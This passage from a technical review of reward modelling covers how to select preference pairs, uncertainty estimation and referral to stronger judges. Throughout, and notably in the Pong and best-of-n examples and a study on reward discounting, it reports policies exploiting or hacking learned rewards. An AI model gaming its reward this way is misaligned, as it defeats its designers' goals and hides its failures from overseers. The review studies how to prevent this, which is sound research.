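That comparison overstates the new rule's advantage, since nearly all of the difference in labels comes from one pair. After about 2,000 labels, the G-optimal rule has also settled the other 99, and the remaining doubt concerns a tenth of a point. The extra labels matter if training can move the policy ten units along the last feature, because getting the sign wrong then means losing a full point instead of gaining one. They don't help if the policy hardly varies in that feature. The number of labels needed also grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and the theory assumes that there are no exact ties. A team should therefore set a smallest gap worth resolving and drop any pair that is probably below it.

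For the design version of their method, Zhao and Jun prove that the leading term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of the fewest any method could need, provided the score gaps are bounded. The proof requires judges to label all the chosen pairs again after the adaptive rounds, because the confidence intervals hold only for pairs chosen without regard to their labels.

Their experiments used Anthropic's public preference data and a linear reward on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. They requested labels in batches of 50 pairs and averaged the results over 50 runs. The one-at-a-time rule had the highest held-out accuracy throughout. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while near-tie sampling started slowly and eventually caught up with the one-at-a-time rule. This pattern makes sense because the pairs that a poor early model scores as near-ties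 often aren't near-ties.

Each learned reward was also used to choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The new rule beat all five alternatives at all three label budgets, though its lead over D-optimal selection was small and some confidence intervals included zero. Best-of-8 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.2, so the test shows slightly better choices under weak optimisation but provides little evidence about exploitation.

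Sampling only near-ties can work badly, as a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features shows. Sixty pairs had large feature differences and clear winners. The other forty were near-ties, with feature differences that were about a seventh as large and all pointed in nearly the same direction. Near-tie sampling put its labels on those forty, and after 20,000 labels it had settled far fewer pairs than any other method. A label on one of the forty gave roughly a fortieth as much information as a label on one of the sixty, because information grows with the square of the feature difference. The rule that chose the least predictable outcomes in the Chatbot Arena experiment may have failed for a similar reason.

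### Pairs for training a policy directly

The case for clear winners comes mainly from work on DPO, where the pairs train the policy itself. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a pair's usefulness depends on the difference in quality between its answers, even if both are worse than what the policy can already write. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and always labelled the larger model's answer as the winner. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original training data for that model, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0.

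Geng and colleagues varied the quality gap between the two answers by building 21 data sets, one for each pairing of seven models of different sizes. Performance rose with the average quality difference up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The two data sets that made the policy worse both paired a 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of a slightly smaller model. During training on these sets, the policy became less likely to give either answer. The researchers suspect it was learning to avoid good behaviour, because both answers were far better than its own.

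Their theory treats the two sources of answers as classifiers of unequal accuracy. Training moves the policy towards the better classifier and away from the worse one. The difference between them points towards the truth even if both are poor, and the useful part of that difference is proportional to the gap in their accuracy. The difference also contains some of their errors, so training helps only up to a point.

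Training on a clear preference can overshoot badly. In one of their smaller experiments, they took a model that normally wrote about 6 bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with 3 headings over answers with 2. It then wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. The data favored more headings, but nothing in it indicated where to stop. This is the same problem as with the linear length reward, here with a perfectly consistent judge.

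In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the gap between answers from a single model. They drew 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They kept the lowest-scoring answer, the highest-scoring answer, and the answers closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven answers form 21 pairs, and the researchers trained a policy on each kind of pair for each of four starting models. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

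| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above the mean | 2 SD below | 48.2% |
| Highest of 200 | Lowest of 200 | about 45% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 1 SD above | 34.6% |

Xiao and colleagues found that a wide gap in score between the two answers worked better than a narrow one, but the widest gap was not the best. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss, which they read as a sign of overfitting. A reward model's errors also collect at the extremes, as in best-of-n. For teams that can't generate 200 answers, Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five as the rejected answer, to approximate one that is two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the method's success suggests that the exact position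 is not critical.

This is consistent with the information formula, because the labels are of a different kind. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that a reward model always picks the answer it scores higher, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes that picks vary. If two answers are 0.2 points apart, a hundred human judgements should split about 55 to 45, and fitting them recovers a small gap. A reward model picks the same answer all hundred times, and DPO then widens the gap between the two. Such labels exaggerate the gap most when the answers are nearly tied. A team that already has the scores could remove this distortion by training on the 55% probability itself.

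Huang and colleagues select pairs by taking the reward model's gap between the two answers and subtracting the gap that the policy already shows. Zhao and Jun's rule also subtracts the current model's gap, so both rules favour pairs on which that model is undecided. Zhao and Jun subtract it from the uncertainty of the estimate, because their task is to learn the reward. Huang and colleagues are teaching a policy a reward that has already been learned, so it is natural for them to start from the known size of the difference instead.

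Close pairs can also be useful for training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used three subsets of 5,000 pairs to confirm that DPO does worse as the rating gap shrinks. They then applied DPO only to the easier pairs and trained the model to imitate the preferred answer in the 7,387 closest ones. This did better than applying DPO to all the pairs. The best share of the data to keep, starting from the easiest pairs, also depends on the size of the model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), it rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

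All these studies measured general answer quality, usually with a language model as judge. None of them plots true reward against KL divergence, so whether clear pairs make it harder for a policy to exploit the learned reward remains open.

### What judges do with hard pairs

People contradict themselves more often on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it much better (74%), and in 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%). The samples are too small to establish the difference, but *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also found that people agreed with each other less when the systems they compared were close in quality.

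Inconsistent judgements alone are no reason to avoid near-ties. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this inconsistency, and $p(1-p)$ already accounts for it. Two independent judgements of a pair agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 59% agreement corresponds to a score gap of about 0.9 and 74% to a gap of about 1.7.

Careless labelling is also a reason to use closer pairs. If one label in ten is a coin flip, a label at a gap of 0 loses 19% of its information, but a label at a gap of 4 loses 77%, because labellers so rarely prefer the lower-reward answer at that gap that accidental labels in its favour outnumber real ones. The best gap along a single feature drops from 2.4 to about 2.0.

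Near-ties are dangerous when judges settle them by an irrelevant habit. Suppose judges faced with two equally good answers pick the longer one half the time and otherwise toss a coin. The longer answer then wins 75% of those comparisons, and the fitted reward scores it 1.1 points higher. Comparing many near-ties would give a very precise estimate of this habit, which training would then exploit.

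*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested for such an effect in legal work. Judges had tended to prefer the higher-quality output, which was usually also longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker output in 300 comparisons to make it the longer one, then asked judges again. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the original preference beyond chance. Some of that may be legitimate, since a good legal answer often has to cover more exceptions.

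Other evidence suggests that errors on hard judgements don't simply average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two data sets leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a judge's state during a session systematically distort labels.

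Fatigue is one plausible cause. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. The study was very small, and its participants labelled single texts rather than comparing pairs. Still, a batch of only near-ties is probably more tiring than a mixed one. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the two answers, which it interprets as a sign of indecision.

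People may also skip hard questions. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) multiplies the expected information of a survey question by the chance that people answer it. The same correction works for pairs. If judges skip 30% of near-ties and 5% of pairs with a gap of 1, the expected information is $0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.175$ for a near-tie and $0.95 \times 0.197 = 0.187$ for the clearer pair. Dividing by the average time per judgement would also account for slow decisions.

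### When the preferences themselves vary

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people with unstable moral preferences and compared two active methods of choosing pairs with random choice. One method picked the pair that the fitted model rated closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney.

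The kind of noise mattered more than the amount. With random error added to each score gap, the Bayesian method stayed ahead of random pairs even at high noise, while the near-tie method lost its lead. When the weights themselves varied from one comparison to the next, both active methods did about as well as random pairs at almost every noise level. This is probably because a shifting weight on age changes the score gap in proportion to the age difference, so the noise grows with the differences within the pair and cancels the benefit of a larger $x$. The effect would be largest for pairs that trade one large difference against another.

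They also tested a single change in preferences, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random sampling again. With ten features and a late change, both active methods did no better than random sampling, and sometimes worse, because they kept choosing pairs based on outdated answers.

These results come from simulations, but real people also choose inconsistently. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney-allocation study in which people departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time on certain repeated pairs, and more often on pairs they found difficult. Judges who compare the helpfulness of two answers may be more consistent than people facing moral dilemmas. A team should expect less from active selection when the judgements are about harm or fairness.

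### A rule for choosing the gap

The team can measure label quality in a small pilot. Two judges each compare the same 100 pairs, half predicted to be near-ties and half predicted to have one answer win about 90% of the time. If the predictions are right and the judges' errors are independent, the judges should agree on about 50% of the near-ties and 82% of the clear pairs, with a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points. Much lower agreement on the clear pairs suggests careless judges or a bad reward. Much higher agreement on the near-ties means that the judges are responding to something the reward model misses, which may be a real merit or a superficial feature. Reversing which answer is longer, as in *JudgmentBench*, helps distinguish the two.

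| Purpose | Close judgements look sound | Close judgements follow surface features |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the reward's weights | Large feature differences, with predicted win rates from 50% to about 90% | Mostly 75–90%; near-ties only where length and style are balanced |
| Pick the best of several answers | Pairs whose winner is least settled, down to the smallest gap that matters | The same, with a larger minimum gap and checks by experts |
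| Train a policy with DPO on scores already in hand | Clear gaps, avoiding the very highest and lowest scores | The same, dropping pairs whose winner changes when length is balanced |

The percentages are judgements based on the calculations above, because no experiment has compared these allocations by training policies until they exploit the learned reward. If preferences vary from day to day, the team should also move some labels from pairs that involve trade-offs to pairs in which one answer is better in most respects.

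Comparisons that test a trained policy against a reference are exempt from the rule, however lopsided they look.

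## Selecting pairs with a neural reward model

To choose pairs by their information, a team needs each pair's feature difference $x$ and an estimate of the probability $p$ that judges prefer the first answer. With a neural reward model, both come from a network that the team is still training. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) shows how to run D-optimal selection in this case and compares it with other ways of choosing pairs.

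### D-optimal selection on the last layer

A reward network usually ends in a linear layer, so its score is $r = w^\top F_\theta(x,y)$, where $F_\theta$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $\theta$ are the weights of all layers before the linear one. Shen and colleagues hold $F_\theta$ fixed while they choose pairs, which turns the problem back into logistic regression.

1. Train the network on a first batch of labels.
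2. Draw a pool of candidate pairs and run their answers through the network. For pair $i$, the difference between the two last-layer outputs is $x_i$, and the difference between the two scores gives $\hat p_i$.
3. Look for the batch $C$ that maximises $\det \sum_{i \in C} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top$.
4. Send the batch to the judges.
5. Retrain every layer on all the labels collected so far and return to step 2.

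Nobody can try every batch of 500 pairs from a pool of 20,000, so Shen and colleagues approximate step 3. They give each pair a weight of 1 if it is in the batch and 0 if it isn't, treat the weights as continuous, and linearise the determinant around the point where every weight is 1. The best batch then consists of the pairs with the largest gradients. Up to a common factor, the gradient for pair $i$ is

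$$\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, x_i^\top M_{\text{pool}}^{-1} x_i,$$

where $M_{\text{pool}}$ is the information that labelling the whole pool would provide. This is the score $v_i$ from the equivalence theorem, computed for equal shares and divided by the number of pairs. The approximation therefore amounts to computing the scores once and taking the top of the list, with no update after each pick.

Skipping the updates can unbalance a batch. Suppose 500 of the 20,000 pairs differ by one unit in length, the rest differ by one unit in quality, and all are near toss-ups. Each length pair scores 39 times as high as a quality pair, so a batch of 500 contains only length pairs. Shen and colleagues also mention drawing pairs at random with probabilities proportional to their gradients. In this example, that would give each kind about half the batch, which is the D-optimal split.

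A past-aware variant adds the information from earlier labels to the matrix before taking the determinant, so that directions those labels already cover count for less. With the gradient approximation, this correction is weak because the pool is much larger than the set of past labels. If the next pool in the example has the same make-up, length pairs still score about 20 times as high as quality pairs, and the second batch also contains only length pairs. Real features overlap more than these two, so the imbalance should usually be milder. A team can avoid the imbalance by picking pairs one at a time and updating the matrix after each pick.

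The size of the last layer also matters. Shen and colleagues used a network with 64 units per layer, so the information matrix for a batch of 125 pairs can have a non-zero determinant. With thousands of last-layer features, the team would have to add a prior, as before.

### Entropy, maximum difference and BatchBALD

Besides the two D-optimal versions, Shen and colleagues tested random sampling and five other rules.

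| Rule | Pairs it selects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Those with a predicted win rate closest to 50% | May include many pairs of nearly identical answers |
| Maximum difference | Those with the largest gap in predicted reward | Most outcomes are easy to predict |
| BatchBALD | The batch whose labels should reveal most about the model's parameters | Needs a Bayesian reward model |
| Design matrix | The D-optimal batch without the factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, much as in Dope | Ignores how predictable each outcome is |
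| Coreset | A small batch that should train nearly the same model as the whole pool | Has no simple formula |

Entropy and BatchBALD measure different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose half of all plausible reward models give one answer in a pair a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, so the entropy rule scores this pair the same as one where every model predicts 50%. BatchBALD builds on a score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which subtracts the average entropy of the individual models' predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. BALD gives the disputed pair 0.37 nats (a unit of information) and the pair where every model predicts 50% zero, because only a label on the disputed pair can show which models are wrong.

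*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that picking the pair with the highest BALD score gives the most information for a single label, but the highest-scoring pairs may not form the best batch. Two labels on the disputed pair provide 0.51 nats, less than the 0.74 their separate scores add up to, because their information overlaps. BatchBALD accounts for this overlap by scoring the batch as a whole. Like Glickman and Jensen's method for sports and games, it is close to D-optimal design with a prior when the uncertainty about the weights is roughly normal.

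In a two-dimensional illustration, D-optimal selection often compared many points with a single one. This resembles the star-shaped comparison graph that does well when each item has its own score. Maximum difference compared the extremes with many other points. Its pairs provide little information if the model is right, but they include the answers the model rates highest, where an exploit would show up.

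### What the experiment found

Shen and colleagues used answers that three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) gave to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data sets. They used public reward models as the gold reward. The learned reward was a network with three hidden layers. It took as input fixed embeddings of the prompt and answer, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

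In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and used 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs as the pool. Each method then selected 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs from it. They tested the learned reward on 2,000 new prompts with 500 answers each, measuring its rank correlation with the gold reward across the answers to each prompt and the gold reward of the answer it ranked first. They ran each setting with five seeds.

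Both D-optimal versions outperformed the other methods on both measures and varied less between seeds. Shen and colleagues report this for every batch size and for a variant in which judges compare answers to different prompts. But they present the results as curves and don't state in the text how large the lead over random sampling was or where random sampling ranked among the remaining methods. The experiment therefore supports D-optimal selection but doesn't show how many labels it saves. The published version, *Active Reward Modeling*, comes with code and embeddings, so a team could measure the saving itself before buying labels.

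Du and colleagues also tested the past-aware variant in the Chatbot Arena experiment, where D-optimal selection had half the policy loss of random sampling. The variant did no better than D-optimal selection, with a policy loss of 2.46 thousandths against 2.45.

D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches, while the other methods showed no clear trend. Smaller batches allow more frequent retraining, which keeps the features and predicted win rates up to date, and they limit the damage from choosing pairs without updates. A budget of 2,000 labels split over six weekly deliveries gives batches of about 330, well within the range tested.

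Comparing answers to different prompts made most methods more efficient, and the entropy rule gained the most. This is probably because the larger pool of pairs includes more near-ties between very different answers, and those pairs are the informative ones. But the gold model scores every answer on one scale, which people may not be able to do. If they were asked whether a poem is better than the solution to an unrelated equation, their judgments could fail to follow any consistent reward.

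### Best-of-500 and full training

Most tests of D-optimal selection measure how well the learned reward ranks pairs, but best-of-500 measures the quality of the one answer that the reward scores highest. A single overrated answer in 500 can therefore spoil the result even if it hardly affects the rank correlation. The KL divergence is also known, about 5.2, unlike in the policy training by Das and colleagues. This makes best-of-500 the closest thing to a direct test of D-optimality under a fixed amount of optimisation.

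A full training run can find exploits that best-of-500 almost never finds. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the learned reward scores it 2 points above all other answers. Best-of-500 has a 0.05% chance of drawing it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the training objective multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and so gives it more than 99% of the time. Actual training might never sample the answer and so never reinforce it, but it samples far more answers than best-of-500 does, and each update changes which answers it samples next.

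The test also covers only one value of $n$, so it can't show whether the gold reward in either arm is already falling. The 500 answers come from the same language model as the pool, so they resemble the reward model's training data more than the answers of a policy trained against it for a long time do.

### Where uncertainty estimates come from

D-optimal selection relies on an estimate of how uncertain the reward is in each direction, which a team can get in several ways.

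The last-layer approximation computes the variance of a reward gap from the information matrix, as for a linear reward, with a prior added. This takes little computation, but it assumes that the earlier layers are right.

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points, and the spread of their scores is used to estimate uncertainty. To save computation, the models can share a frozen language model and differ only in a small network on top, called a head, or in adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights inserted into the frozen model. Monte Carlo dropout instead uses one network, switching off random units at prediction time and measuring how much the score changes.

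An epistemic neural network has an extra random input. Each value of this input produces one plausible reward function, and the spread in predicted rewards across values is the uncertainty. In practice, the input may select one of several heads, which makes the network an ensemble.

These uncertainty estimates are meaningful for the gap between two answers' scores, but often misleading for a single answer. Suppose one member of an ensemble scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10. The standard deviation of each answer's score is about 7, yet both members make the same predictions, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of rewards for a prompt. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, therefore estimate uncertainty only for pairs. A team that needs an estimate for a single answer can measure the uncertainty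 of the gap between that answer and a reference answer for the same prompt, or train the ensemble with a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar answers

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four of these methods: 20 small heads, eight adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained them on three preference data sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Their main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

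No method did best throughout, and the choice of underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian last layer and the small heads, which both keep that model frozen, improved a lot when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. When it was a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout. This matters for last-layer D-optimal selection, which also depends on the quality of its features, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A team would probably do better to start from an existing reward model than from a general-purpose one.

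As models grew, the share of predictions that were confident and right rose faster than the share that were confident and wrong fell. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from size to overconfidence. An uncertainty estimate can't help with confident errors, because a selection rule based on it will tend to skip the pairs where they occur.

RewardBench is also a fairly easy test, because its answers do not come from a policy trained against the reward. Good calibration on it therefore does not show that the estimates will be reliable on such a policy's outputs. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates in isolation.

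The length example shows how they could fail. The true reward rises to 0.5 at length 1 and falls to −1.0 at length 4, and the pool has no answers longer than 1. Suppose the network's length feature levels off above 1, because no training example required it to distinguish longer answers. An answer of length 4 then has the same last-layer output as one of length 1, so it gets the same reward, 0.5, which is 1.5 points too high. It also gets the same standard error, about 0.11 with 320 length labels, so the last-layer estimate does not reveal the error. Heads on the same frozen features would share the error, so their disagreement would not reveal it either.

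Xu and colleagues try to reduce this problem by limiting how much the network's layers can stretch differences between inputs, and by adding a final layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Their model, trained on 6,766 comparisons, was on average more uncertain about pairs from two benchmarks than about pairs like those in its training data. It was also less accurate on the more uncertain pairs. So uncertainty can flag unfamiliar pairs, although it may still miss particular errors.

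### Penalising uncertain answers

The team can also use an uncertainty estimate once it has a learned reward, by subtracting a penalty:

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y)$$

Here $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer then needs both a high score and low uncertainty to rank highest.

Yu and colleagues tested such a penalty with best-of-$n$. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy, and used its prediction error as $u$. The error is small for answers like those in the network's training data and larger for unusual ones. The table shows the share of correct answers at $n = 512$.

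| Task | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced exploitation. But the last column shows the results of ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer, which worked better on two of the three tasks than combining reward and typicality. So much of the benefit may come from avoiding strange answers rather than from using the reward more carefully. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the overrated wrong answer was also not in the required format, which the penalty would detect without assessing the mathematics.

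In two further tests, the penalty's effectiveness depended on its weight and on the size of the predictor. Accuracy on school mathematics was 80–81% when the penalty had 60% or 80% of the total weight, but 72.5% when it had 20%. Larger predictors made the penalty less effective because they also learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers. Accuracy at $n = 512$ was 78–80% with the larger predictors and 81–82% with the smaller ones.

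*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies the idea during reinforcement learning. The method reduces the weight of a reward when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when simulated annotators give different ratings. It cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated tasks. The case for the method depends on larger reward errors coming with greater uncertainty. This is not true of the linear length reward, whose error at length 4 is 3 points even though its standard error there, with 320 length labels, is below 0.5.

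*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that keeping a policy closer to its reference during training on a fixed data set increased reward hacking when the policy later trained on its own outputs. Staying close to a reference is a different kind of caution from penalizing uncertain rewards, but the result is still a reason to test the final policy rather than assume that cautious early training made it safe.

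Choosing pairs well makes an uncertainty penalty less likely to steer the policy away from good answers. Suppose the learned reward puts an unusual answer 1.0 point above the reference answer, with a standard error of 0.8, and a familiar answer 0.5 above it, with a standard error of 0.1. Subtracting one standard error leaves 0.2 and 0.4, so the familiar answer scores higher. Four times as much information about the unusual answer would halve its standard error and leave 0.6 if the estimate stayed at 1.0. The policy could then use the better answer. This works with last-layer and ensemble estimates of uncertainty, which shrink as labels arrive. The penalty of Yu and colleagues depends only on how unusual an answer is, so new labels do not reduce it.

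### Referring uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A penalty discourages the policy from giving answers whose reward is uncertain, even good ones. A team with access to a better judge can have it check those answers instead. Xu and colleagues used a fast reward model to compare most pairs and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before judging. They measured uncertainty as $\sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$, where $\phi$ describes the pair, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and $\Sigma$ is the inverse of an information matrix built from the terms $p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^\top$ plus a prior. D-optimal selection is meant to reduce this same quantity.

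To test whether the uncertainty estimate helps, they compared it with referring the same number of pairs at random.

| Benchmark | Share referred | No referral | Random | Most uncertain | All referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 24% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 43% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

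The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. But even with equal computing time (about 540 seconds on RewardBench), referring the most uncertain 24% of pairs to it gave 90.6% accuracy, while referring a random 43% gave 89.1%.

The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues trained policies this way. With about 18% of comparisons referred based on uncertainty, the policy won 29.8% of its contests on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. Random referral gave 28.5% and no referral 28.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the lead could be due to chance. On MT-Bench, random referral did slightly better at the lowest referral rate, and uncertainty-based referral did better at the higher ones. These benchmarks measure general quality only at the end of training, so they don't show how the true reward changed as the policy moved away from its starting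 point.

Referral lets the team keep selecting pairs during training, when it can ask about answers that the original pool didn't contain. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judge's verdicts to the reward model's training data and sending the most uncertain pairs to people. The judge can have its own biases, and pairs on which the reward model is confidently wrong are never referred to it. A team can look for such errors by also referring a small random share of the confident pairs.

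### When retraining changes the features

Last-layer selection treats the features as fixed, but retraining on the new labels changes them, so a batch that was well balanced when the team chose it may not be afterward.

For example, suppose judges care about a confident tone but the network's last layer does not yet represent it. Two answers that differ only in tone have almost the same features, so their $x$ is close to zero and D-optimal selection ignores the pair. If other labels happen to reveal the preference, retraining may create a feature for tone, but few of the existing comparisons will differ along that feature, so the estimate of its weight will be imprecise. Choosing a fixed share of pairs at random gives such features a chance to appear.

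In the past-aware variant, the information from earlier labels depends on both the features and the predicted win rates, so the team has to recompute it for every past comparison after each retraining. *RewardUQ* avoids this computation by leaving out the factor $p(1-p)$, as Das and colleagues did, and adding each new label to a running total. That shortcut is valid only while the features don't change. Recomputing everything is easy with fixed embeddings and a small network. Shen and colleagues could retrain their network on 10,000 labels in a few minutes. A team that fine-tunes the whole language model has to run all the past answers through it again.

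Retraining is harmless if it only mixes the old features into new linear combinations and the team recomputes the past information. The ranking of designs then stays the same, as it does after a change of units.

Du and colleagues analyse the cost of learned features in a related setting, where the features describe judges' biases. If the team learns them from $m$ earlier comparisons and then collects $n$ new labels, the expected loss is approximately

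$$\frac{\Phi}{n} + \frac{C}{m},$$

where both $\Phi$ and $C$ depend on the design. New labels reduce only the first term. A design that would be better with perfect features, because its $\Phi$ is lower, can therefore do worse if its $C$ is higher. In one of their simulated cases, learning the features from a quarter as many comparisons as there were new labels doubled the loss.

A team can check how quickly its designs become outdated. After retraining, it selects a batch from the same pool twice, once with the old network and once with the new one, using the same past labels. Two unrelated batches of 500 from a pool of 20,000 would share about 12 pairs. If the overlap is not much larger than that, the old features were a poor basis for choosing pairs, and the team should use smaller batches or put more of its labels on random pairs until the features change less with retraining.

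## Active selection and random sampling in control tasks

Simulated robots and video games come with a programmed reward, which researchers can use as the gold reward. Experiments usually score a policy by its true return, which is the total gold reward over a run. A low true return can mean that the policy exploited the learned reward or that it never learned the task. Few experiments also report the learned return, which would distinguish the two cases because it stays high under exploitation and is low when the policy has learned nothing.

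### Queries chosen by disagreement

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward networks, each to a different resample of the labels. For each batch, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had every network predict which clip in each pair a judge would prefer, and sent judges the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

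Christiano and colleagues tested selection by disagreement against random selection, using 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. Selection by disagreement had no consistent advantage and did worse on some tasks. They call it a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the value of each label. Their curves average only five runs per robotics task and three per game, so small differences between the two methods are weak evidence.

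Active selection and random sampling both drew clips from the policy's current behavior, and changing that mattered more than the choice between them. When all the labels came from the beginning of training, the policies did badly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. The learned reward had captured only part of the task, and the policies exploited the gap. The curves show true reward, so a similar collapse with random sampling would have been visible, but the paper describes none.

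True return also depends on how easy a reward is to learn from. With 1,400 labels, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better on the robotics tasks than policies trained on the true one, perhaps because the learned reward assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to success. A selection rule may therefore raise the true return without making the reward more accurate or harder to exploit.

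### Judges with different faults

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six kinds of simulated judge. One always picks the clip with more true reward. The other five each differ from it in one way: one samples its choice from the Bradley-Terry model, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one skips pairs in which both clips are poor, one declares close pairs tied, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip.

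One experiment compared selection rules on a single task, making a four-legged robot walk, with ten runs per rule. The training algorithm, PEBBLE, draws candidate pairs from all of the policy's stored past behaviour. Picking the pairs on which three reward networks disagreed gave higher true returns than uniform sampling, as did picking those for which a single network's prediction had the highest entropy. A coverage rule, which picks pairs as unlike one another as possible, did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

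The coverage rule measures how much the robot's recorded states differ, whether or not those differences affect the reward. D-optimal selection measures differences in the reward model's features, so the coverage rule's failure is not evidence against D-optimal selection.

The disagreement and entropy rules also sent more near-ties to the judge who declares ties, but they still produced better policies. A declared tie is informative because it trains the reward model to give the pair similar scores, whereas a perfect judge's forced choice exaggerates the gap. On the walking task, policies did better with the judge who declares ties than with the perfect one.

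Lee and colleagues also plotted learned and true reward during runs of trained policies, and the two aligned reasonably well. This directly checks for gross exploitation, but they used the perfect judge and did not compare selection rules. The gain from selecting pairs by disagreement and entropy may simply reflect faster learning.

More recently, *LEMUR* (2026), which studied judges with conflicting preferences, found that entropy-based selection from a pool ten times the batch size gave only a modest gain, and that clip length mattered more. Christiano and colleagues had likewise found that longer clips helped more per comparison, though less per frame. A team planning a robot study should settle the clip length before working on a selection rule.

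### Five uncertainty estimates

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested whether the benefit of active selection depends on how uncertainty is estimated. They fitted small reward networks with five methods and ran each method twice, once with random pairs and once with the pairs whose labels should reveal most about the network's weights, as measured by the BALD score described earlier.

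Three of the methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, and a Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights. A fourth sampled many plausible sets of weights for the last layer. The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, describes the network's weights with 200 numbers and updates a normal distribution over those numbers after each label.

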